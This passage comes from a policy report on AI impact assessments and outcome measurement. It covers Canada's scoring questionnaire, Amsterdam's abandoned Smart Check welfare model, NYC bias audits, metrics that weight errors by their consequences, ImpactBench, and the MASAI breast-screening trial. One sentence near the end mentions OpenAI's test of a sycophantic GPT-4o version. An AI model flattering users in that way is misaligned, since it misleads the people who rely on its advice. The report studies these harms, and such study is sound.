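| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

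Suppose a system scores 92 for risk, which is 54% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points it would stay in Level III. The level determines the department's duties.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | Final decision | Special approval |
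|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | System may decide | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Head of department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

Some duties, such as monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to contest decisions, apply at every impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in employment insurance lists a duty to explain the main factors behind a decision, but no special training or approval.

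Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final results on a government website. They must also review the questionnaire on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

One weakness of the scoring that matters for hidden harms is that impact on people makes up less than a third of the risk score. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and the type of decision would get 60 points, or 36%. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be rated moderate. In practice such a system would probably handle personal data and score more, but a department can still reach a reassuring total through good answers about data and project management.

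The other weakness is in how the assessment handles questions a department can't answer. The department must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. But it isn't cautious for questions about risk, because a team that investigates a possible harm and finds it will score higher than a team that never looked, and may face stricter duties as a result.

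The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire has improved over the years. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on safeguards. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the designers have repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring.

### Rules in other places

*Article 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many of the AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than on developers. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks to those people,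 the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for many of the systems that need a rights assessment.

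The amendments kept the assessment but made it easier to complete. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers can refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers the same points. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries that this could narrow the assessment to data protection. In a data protection assessment of the benefits tool, the department might check who can see a claimant's bank statements but not how she would pay the rent if it stopped her payments.

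Deployers must send the completed form to a regulator, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. They don't have to publish the whole assessment, although public bodies generally have to enter a summary in an EU database.

The other main schemes are looser or narrower.

| Scheme | Who acts | When | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum, April 2025 | Federal agencies with "high-impact" AI | Before use, or by April 2026 for existing systems | A list of AI uses and a summary of waivers, but not the assessments |
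| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies offering "high-impact" AI, which must "make efforts" to assess it | Before offering the product | No general duty to publish the assessment |
| HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe | Any government or company that chooses to use it | Throughout the system's life | Left to the user or national law |
| ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Throughout the system's life | Left to the organisation |

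The American memorandum required agencies to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet its minimum requirements, unless a senior official granted a waiver. South Korea relies on an incentive, since public bodies are supposed to favour products that have been through an assessment.

HUDERIA gives the most attention to people outside the organisation. It begins by studying the context, includes consultation with those affected, and judges each harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Keeping these ratings separate would distinguish a near-certain nuisance from an unlikely death, which multiplying them into a single score does not. But neither HUDERIA nor the ISO standard is binding in itself.

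### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam assessed its welfare-fraud tool, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than most cities would. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay payments to people who need them. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

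The model, trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Municipality of Amsterdam's register of algorithms, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI. The city also consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

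Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some of the variables it had considered, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

### Testing Smart Check for bias

The city then ran the model on recent applications. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

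| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The model was therefore biased against either group, depending on the metric. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because the harm comes from needless investigations.

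In training the model, the city gave less weight to past cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors, and more weight to cases in which they had made none. This almost eliminated the gap the city was targeting, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The city also tested its own caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations test the process they are about to replace, and this test revealed a harm that the city had not been measuring. The people affected were less surprised. A long-standing member of the Participation Council told the journalists that the group had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

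### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with consequences for the applicants. In internal tests it had seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it was no better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation, and it flagged more than the city had intended. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

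Some of this was fixable. Over half the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably flagged too many. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised the score needed for a flag. The change in bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants, and half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. (The 15% and the equal split are illustrative.)

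The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

According to the register entry, the model was expected to treat groups more equally, spot errors better than staff and lead to fewer needless investigations. The pilot confirmed none of these predictions. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists all three as advantages, although it marks the tool as out of use. Live testing found problems that the written assessments had missed. The assessments still helped, because the city had committed to checking for bias and had decided what to measure.

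The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased, so stopping did not make the welfare office fair. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks it started with the wrong problem and could have built a tool to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. People assessing a finished proposal are unlikely to suggest such an alternative.

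### How many harms assessors foresee

Smart Check is a single case, and the city was unusually open about its failure. Researchers would have to compare many assessments with what happened after launch to find out how many harms assessors usually miss. Such evidence is scarce, partly because organisations seldom publish both their assessments and what happened afterwards.

Two teams assessing the same system separately could produce a rough estimate of how many harms they both missed. Suppose one lists 20 harms, the other lists 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found six of the first team's 20 harms, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the harms, there are about 50 in total (15 ÷ 0.3). Together the teams have listed 29, so they have missed about 21. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. It assumes that the teams work independently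 and that all harms are equally easy to spot. Two teams with the same training will probably overlook some of the same harms, in which case they have missed more than estimated.

Evidence suggests that many assessors lack the skills and tools to find hidden harms. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed developers, users and experts and found that many people working with high-risk systems do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most examined the model or its outputs. Assessors who rely on these measures will be much better equipped to detect a biased score than to discover that a family cannot pay its rent.

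Some harms may also be impossible to confirm in advance. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience supports this, since the adjusted model looked fair until the city used it on new applicants.

### Whether organisations comply

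Impact assessments can find hidden harms only if departments carry them out. In Canada, users of the questionnaire include the employment and transport departments and the national police. But a list of completed assessments doesn't show how many are missing. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst notes doubts about how often departments complete the form when they should. These doubts come partly from a 2021 newspaper report that the defence department had avoided the rules when it used AI.

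Since July 2023, a related rule in New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or staff. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 20% of men and 12% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.6. Employers must publish a summary of the audit but do not have to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

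Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool.

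Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Assessors with a stake in the result

The people best placed to assess a system are often those who want to launch it. They know how it works, but they also have deadlines to meet, and their budgets and careers depend on the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman, and they would probably have been no more candid in a self-assessment.

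Selbst explains how private companies could undermine impact assessments without lying. An assessment law has to be somewhat vague because regulators don't know enough about each system to say exactly what a company should examine. Companies fill in the details, and tend to choose ones that suit their existing aims. Research on American employment law found that firms responded to a duty not to discriminate by setting up diversity offices and training courses, which courts accepted as evidence of compliance even if little had changed for workers. An AI company could similarly hire an ethics officer and complete every form without changing any of its products.

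Hiring outside assessors does not fully solve the problem. Selbst points out that they depend on the companies they assess for income, and may want a reputation for being easy to work with. Public funding, or a regulator that assigns the assessors, would weaken this incentive, but the company would still control much of the information.

Selbst nevertheless supports assessments as a step towards better rules, and distinguishes two aims. The first is to make designers consider harm early enough to prevent it, which Selbst expects to work only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second is to record what designers chose and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it. This record is useful even with only partial cooperation. If ten companies explain how they chose the data for their hiring tools and four do so honestly, a regulator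 still knows more than before.

This is a good argument for assessments, but it depends on open questions, so it is weaker for the versions that governments have adopted. In Canada's questionnaire, for example, respondents choose from a list to say who collected the training data. Selbst would have designers describe their data, explain why they chose it and say what effects they expect. If an unexpected harm appears later, investigators can go back to that explanation, whereas they would learn very little from a ticked box. The EU's planned questionnaire could have the same weakness if it is mostly boxes to tick.

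Closed questions also limit what counts as a harm. Selbst cites a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin about an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food. The algorithm passes its checks for fairness, accountability and transparency because none of them covers whether people should be turned into food at all.

Open-ended questions, however, produce prose answers that are hard to compare, and a company can fill pages with phrases such as "potential impacts on well-being". A regulator could reduce this vagueness by asking for predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as "Fewer than 2% of the families we check will fall behind with the rent within three months" rather than "Some claimants may experience stress". The department would then know what to measure after launch, and would have a reason to stop if the figure was 10%.

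### Delay and the power to say no

Assessments take time, and delay can cause harm. If a hospital spends six months assessing stroke software, its patients go without faster treatment during that time. Canada addresses this by requiring less for systems with lower scores, which is sensible if the scores are right. An assessor can also include the harm caused by waiting in the assessment. Selbst, however, counts slower development among the benefits of assessment, because it gives the public time to respond.

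A more serious objection is that an organisation can describe a harm accurately and then go ahead with the project anyway. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency that has properly studied the damage a project will do may still approve it. The Act has ambitious aims, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that its requirements were essentially procedural. New York City's audit law likewise lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a poor audit result.

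Publicity arguably has some effect by itself. Reisman and colleagues say that environmental review has been credited with making agencies more sensitive to environmental damage, though it did not end the damage. Publicity also helped to stop Smart Check, because Groot Wassink expected other parties to criticise a biased system. But publicity works best on elected officials who have to defend their decisions. A company that sends its assessment only to a regulator faces much less pressure, unless the regulator can block the product.

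Who can stop a project matters as much as whether anyone can. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected more than a year before the pilot but could only advise. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after years of work. In Canada, a Level IV system needs approval from outside the department that wants it, but guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat only recommends involving affected groups in consultations on peer review, and only where possible. Giving such groups a veto would be risky, because they might block a tool that would help people they don't represent. A milder rule would require the organisation to answer their objections in public before it signs a contract, when it is still easier to change course.

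## Metrics and trials that record effects on people

An impact assessment is largely a set of predictions. Testing them requires measuring how a system affects people, but the companies that develop the largest AI models publish little about those effects.

### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reviewed reporting on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They examined 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source on how much detail it gave about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

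| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "We check for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result, with little about how the evaluators got it |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result in context |

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside studies of each subject, so a study with nothing to report would rarely be in the sample, whereas a release report that leaves out privacy gets a 0 for it. But the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. Only 8% of release reports, or about 15, contained anything on data and moderation labour. Outsiders can't supply this information, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

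Environmental reporting has become worse, with its average score falling from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter covers a different mix of developers, and sometimes only a handful of models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The overall trend in bias reporting is less clear, because the average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

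The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. Some said there were no good tests for bias or not enough staff to run them. Among the others, one said the environment "has become a touchy subject", and another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. That second person said companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content gets the most attention, apparently because offensive outputs embarrass the companies that use the model. The decline in environmental reporting is more damning than the lack of reporting on labour, because developers had already shown that they could report environmental information.

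These scores measure how detailed a report is, not the quality of the evaluation it describes. A company that thoroughly described a useless test for bias could get a 3. The seven subjects concern the model and its production. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as effects on trust or inequality, so a developer could get full marks without knowing how its model had affected any of its users.

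### Weighting errors by their consequences

Counting dangerous errors more heavily than trivial ones is a modest improvement on accuracy. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried this for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a paper led by researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A controller might tell a pilot to descend to 24,000 feet after passing a certain point. A language model processing this instruction has to extract the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and the condition. The usual metric, F1, penalises both missed details and wrongly added ones, and counts every detail equally.

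The researchers asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of detail. From the answers they gave callsigns and altitudes a weight of 1, conditions 0.5, radio frequencies 0.4 and the name of the next controller 0.2. If x is the share of the total weight that a model misses, there are two ways to score an instruction:

linear score = 1 − x

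geometric score ≈ 0.00001^x

The instruction to descend has a total weight of 2.5, so the scores are as follows.

| Detail missed | x | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Condition | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Altitude | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

A model that gets the altitude wrong still receives 60% under the linear score, although no controller would consider the instruction 60% safe. The geometric score prevents correct details from making up for a dangerous mistake.

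Chang and colleagues tested eight models on 500 instructions from public recordings. The best, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 0.74 and a geometric score of 0.54. Its linear score was 0.77, so the weights alone made little difference. The geometric score also depends on an arbitrary constant, 0.00001. Raising the constant to 0.01 would raise the score for missing the altitude from 0.01 to 0.16. The researchers report that changing the constant left the main rankings stable, but 0.54 is not a measure of danger. The share of instructions that GPT-5.4 got entirely right, 44%, is easier to interpret.

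There is better evidence that the geometric score tracks something important. Controllers rated 200 outputs for how acceptable they would be in practice. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the linear score (0.59) or F1 (0.44).

In a second test, models had to judge how dangerous it would be if a pilot repeated an instruction wrongly. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus were about equally accurate at telling correct repetitions from incorrect ones (79% and 78%). But GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in only 5%, a difference that does not show up in their accuracy. The new metric can also mislead, because a model that called everything extremely dangerous would never rate a risk too low. Llama 3.1 8B rated the risk too low in 3% of cases, but it chose the right level of risk in only 24%.

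Developers can also account for consequences in training. The researchers trained the same small model with an ordinary objective and with one that gave critical details more weight. The second objective raised the share of instructions the model got completely right from 40% to 58%, and raised its F1 score, a measure of ordinary accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.77.

Even with a good scoring rule, we learn little from a test that is too easy. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-4o mini on a measure that weights errors by their consequences. The model scored 0.45 when it worked from clean transcripts, but 0.07 when a widely used speech recognition program first had to transcribe the radio recordings.

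Weights of this kind also cover only the harm from wrong outputs. If the benefits department counted a needless check as five times as bad as a missed overpayment, its score would reflect its errors better. The score would still not change if a correct flag led to a debt that a family could not repay.

### Benchmarks with many metrics

Another approach is to measure more things. In 2022, developers mostly reported accuracy and often tested their models on different tasks. That year, researchers at Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which scored 30 models on a common set of tasks for accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. This made it much easier to see whether a more accurate model was worse in other ways. But all seven metrics describe a model's outputs or the resources needed to produce them. The toxicity score,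 for instance, measures how often a model produces offensive text but not how many people that text upsets.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric specifies a behaviour and labels it as good or bad for people. For example, guiding a student towards their own solution is good, while doing the work for them is bad. A simulated teenager or adult has a six-turn conversation with the model being tested, and another language model judges whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, or six per metric for each model.

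The models showed good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided bad ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development (45.9% and 16.3%) and were generally strong on privacy, creativity and emotional support. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for good behaviours and 38.6 points for avoiding bad ones, so comparing the models only on helpfulness would miss the larger difference. The rankings also changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each metric.

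Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review some of the conversations. The experts' majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, meaning that agreement was two thirds of the way from the roughly 50% expected by chance to 100%.

### Whether a measure captures the harm it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The American hospital algorithm used medical cost as a measure of illness, for which it had poor construct validity. Rismani and colleagues cite research showing that common fairness metrics often reflect a confusion between the idea of fairness and one particular way of calculating it. They also found that only a quarter of published AI ethics measures assess how people interact with a system's outputs.

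No human users take part in ImpactBench's conversations. A bad score is evidence of harm to people only if the judge identified the behaviour correctly, real users would have prompted the same behaviour, and that behaviour hurts them.

The expert review supports only the judge's verdicts. It suggests that they are usually right about what happened in a conversation, although about one in six is open to dispute. Experts cannot tell from a transcript whether a real teenager would have written the same messages. Real users also come back for months. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could hardly develop in six turns, so at best the benchmark detects chatbot behaviour that might encourage it.

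Whether the measured behaviour hurts anyone varies by metric. The evidence of harm is fairly strong for learning, because pupils in the Turkish school trial did worse in the exam after practising with a chatbot that gave them answers, so a model that does simulated students' work for them is a credible risk to real students. The same behaviour is no problem for an accountant who just wants a finished spreadsheet. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues require contributors to justify each metric, for example with peer-reviewed research, but an association between a behaviour and a harm doesn't prove that the behaviour causes the harm.

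A direct test of ImpactBench would randomly assign classes to use one of two models with very different scores for learning, then compare the pupils' marks in exams taken without AI. If the better-scoring model led to better marks, schools could rely on the benchmark with more confidence and would not need a new trial for every model. Until such tests are done, ImpactBench provides good evidence of how models behave in simulated conversations and plausible warnings about their effects.

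### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

An outcome trial measures an AI system's effects on people by comparing what happens with and without the system. One of the largest is the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested both accuracy and speed in breast cancer screening.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers excluded 19 women from the analysis.

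The detection and workload figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), and the interval cancer figures come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
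| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

(The third row is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.)

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. If the trial had measured only these outcomes, it would have shown that the system was accurate and saved work, but not whether the women were better off.

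The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If reading fewer mammograms twice had made screening less safe, more of these cancers should have appeared.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, meets that test. The result does not show that AI lowers the rate, because a difference this size could easily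 be due to chance (p = 0.41). News coverage often reported a 12% reduction as if it were established. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it makes a screening programme look better because each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this measure doesn't distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis.

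The kinds of cancer that AI found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were invasive and small. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, about half were high-grade and none were in the lowest grade. Researchers can learn more from the next screening round, when women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly found cancers early. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

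The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity, so the results could not reveal a disparity like the one in the American hospital algorithm. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes.

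Even so, MASAI is the best evidence in this field against assuming that gains in speed and accuracy bring hidden harms. The researchers identified the harm that faster reading was most likely to cause, measured it in over 100,000 women and ruled out a large increase. How the clinics used the AI may have mattered as much as its accuracy. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the clinics saved time on those least likely to show cancer.

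### High scores on simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has even more impressive scores but has not yet had this kind of test. The system asks questions and orders tests before it names a disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

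These differences are large, and there is no reason to doubt that the system is better than the doctors at this task, which used simulated patients. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study estimated the cost of the tests each side ordered but did not establish patient outcomes, and a hospital study is planned.

The benefit could be smaller in a hospital. Generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists, so the realistic alternative is better than 36%. Published cases have a definite and usually serious diagnosis, but many people who see a doctor have nothing serious, and they risk a chain of unnecessary tests.

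Doctors may also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors have had time to get used to such tools, but a hospital still needs to know how well its doctors do with the system and what happens to their patients. It could give the system to randomly chosen teams and record how soon patients got the right treatment, how many had procedures they did not need and how many came back within a month.

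### Monitoring after deployment

A trial measures a system's effects at one time and in one set of places. Radiologists may later rely on the software more, or a clinic may buy new machines that produce slightly different images. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that hospitals should introduce AI with continuous monitoring, because its effects might vary between regions and over time.

Accuracy is the simplest thing to monitor, but a model can keep a good AUC while it does harm. It is safer to also track what happens to people. For the benefits tool, that would mean tracking rent arrears and abandoned claims as well as the share of flags that are correct.

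To tell whether the tool is affecting people, the department needs to compare outcomes with and without it. It could leave a random 5% of claims under the old procedure. A general rise in rents, for example, would then affect both groups, so a difference between them would point to the tool. If it can't split claims this way, it could introduce the tool in one office after another, in random order, and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a trial of AI in stroke care that used this design in four stroke centres.

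Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, although they cannot show how common those harms are, because many people never complain. For instance, once several claimants had complained that they lost a job offer because of a check, the department could add a question about work to its follow-up survey.

Someone also has to decide in advance what result would lead to a change. Rismani and colleagues found that many ethics measures come without guidance on what threshold should trigger action. Without a threshold, a manager who sees arrears rise from 5% to 7% can keep waiting for another quarter's figures.

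### When models change faster than trials

The strongest practical objection to outcome trials is that they take too long. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Developers of language models release new versions every few months, so a version tested in a trial that long would no longer be sold when the results came out.

Trials are slowest when the harm is rare. Suppose AI really reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming this at the usual level of significance. Common harms are much easier to detect. If checks raised the share of families behind on rent from 5% to 10%, about 430 families in each group would be enough.

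Measuring effects on people can be inexpensive for online companies, because they already run A/B tests on a large scale. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o recorded mainly whether people liked the answers, but the expensive part, random assignment, was already in place. OpenAI could have asked some of the same users a few weeks later about decisions they had made on the chatbot's advice. Having more users does not shorten the wait for harms that take two years to appear.

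Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that researchers too often treat deployment as the end of their work and that reviewers don't demand rigorous evidence of its effects. They also argue that researchers have a duty to design field experiments well because these experiments directly affect the people in them. A trial too small to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing, so a quick trial is not always better than none.

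Researchers can keep up with new versions by combining an old trial with a faster comparison of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms, which required no new patients. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there is little reason to expect the update to catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. However, a comparison on old images cannot measure how radiologists would react to the newer version's marks.

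A trial can also test the part of the process that changes least. The benefits department may update its tool every month, but a check involves the same letters, forms and delays each time. The department could randomly choose which flagged families to check, then compare the rent arrears of checked and unchecked families three months later. At 100 flagged claims a month, it would have its 860 families in about nine months. It could then estimate the harm from each new version by multiplying the effect of one check by the number of checks, as long as the tool kept flagging similar families. It would need a new trial if a later version flagged poorer families or if the department began to stop payments during checks.

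## Choosing between systems when metrics conflict

Measuring a harm makes a difference only if the result affects how developers train a system, whether a company releases it or which system a customer buys. That requires someone to decide how much accuracy or speed they would give up to reduce the harm.

### Weights and limits

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits department three models for ranking claims. Trials have shown how many families fall behind on rent because of the checks each model triggers.

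| Model | Accuracy | Families in arrears per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 8 |
| B | 93% | 3 |
| C | 90% | 2 |

One way to choose is to combine the two metrics in a weighted sum:

score = accuracy − λ × harm

Here accuracy is in percentage points and harm is the number of families in arrears per 1,000 claims. The weight, λ, is the number of points of accuracy that the department would give up to keep one more family per 1,000 claims out of arrears. A point of accuracy is ten correct classifications per 1,000, so a weight of 1 treats one family in arrears as being as bad as ten wrong classifications.

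| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 89.6 | A |
| 1 | 87 | 90 | 88 | B |
| 4 | 63 | 81 | 82 | C |

Moving from A to B loses 20 correct classifications and spares five families, or four classifications per family, so B is better than A once the weight passes 0.4. Moving from B to C loses 30 classifications and spares one family, so C is better than B only when the weight is above 3. A department that looks only at accuracy has also chosen a weight of zero.

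The alternative is a constraint:

maximise accuracy, subject to harm ≤ h

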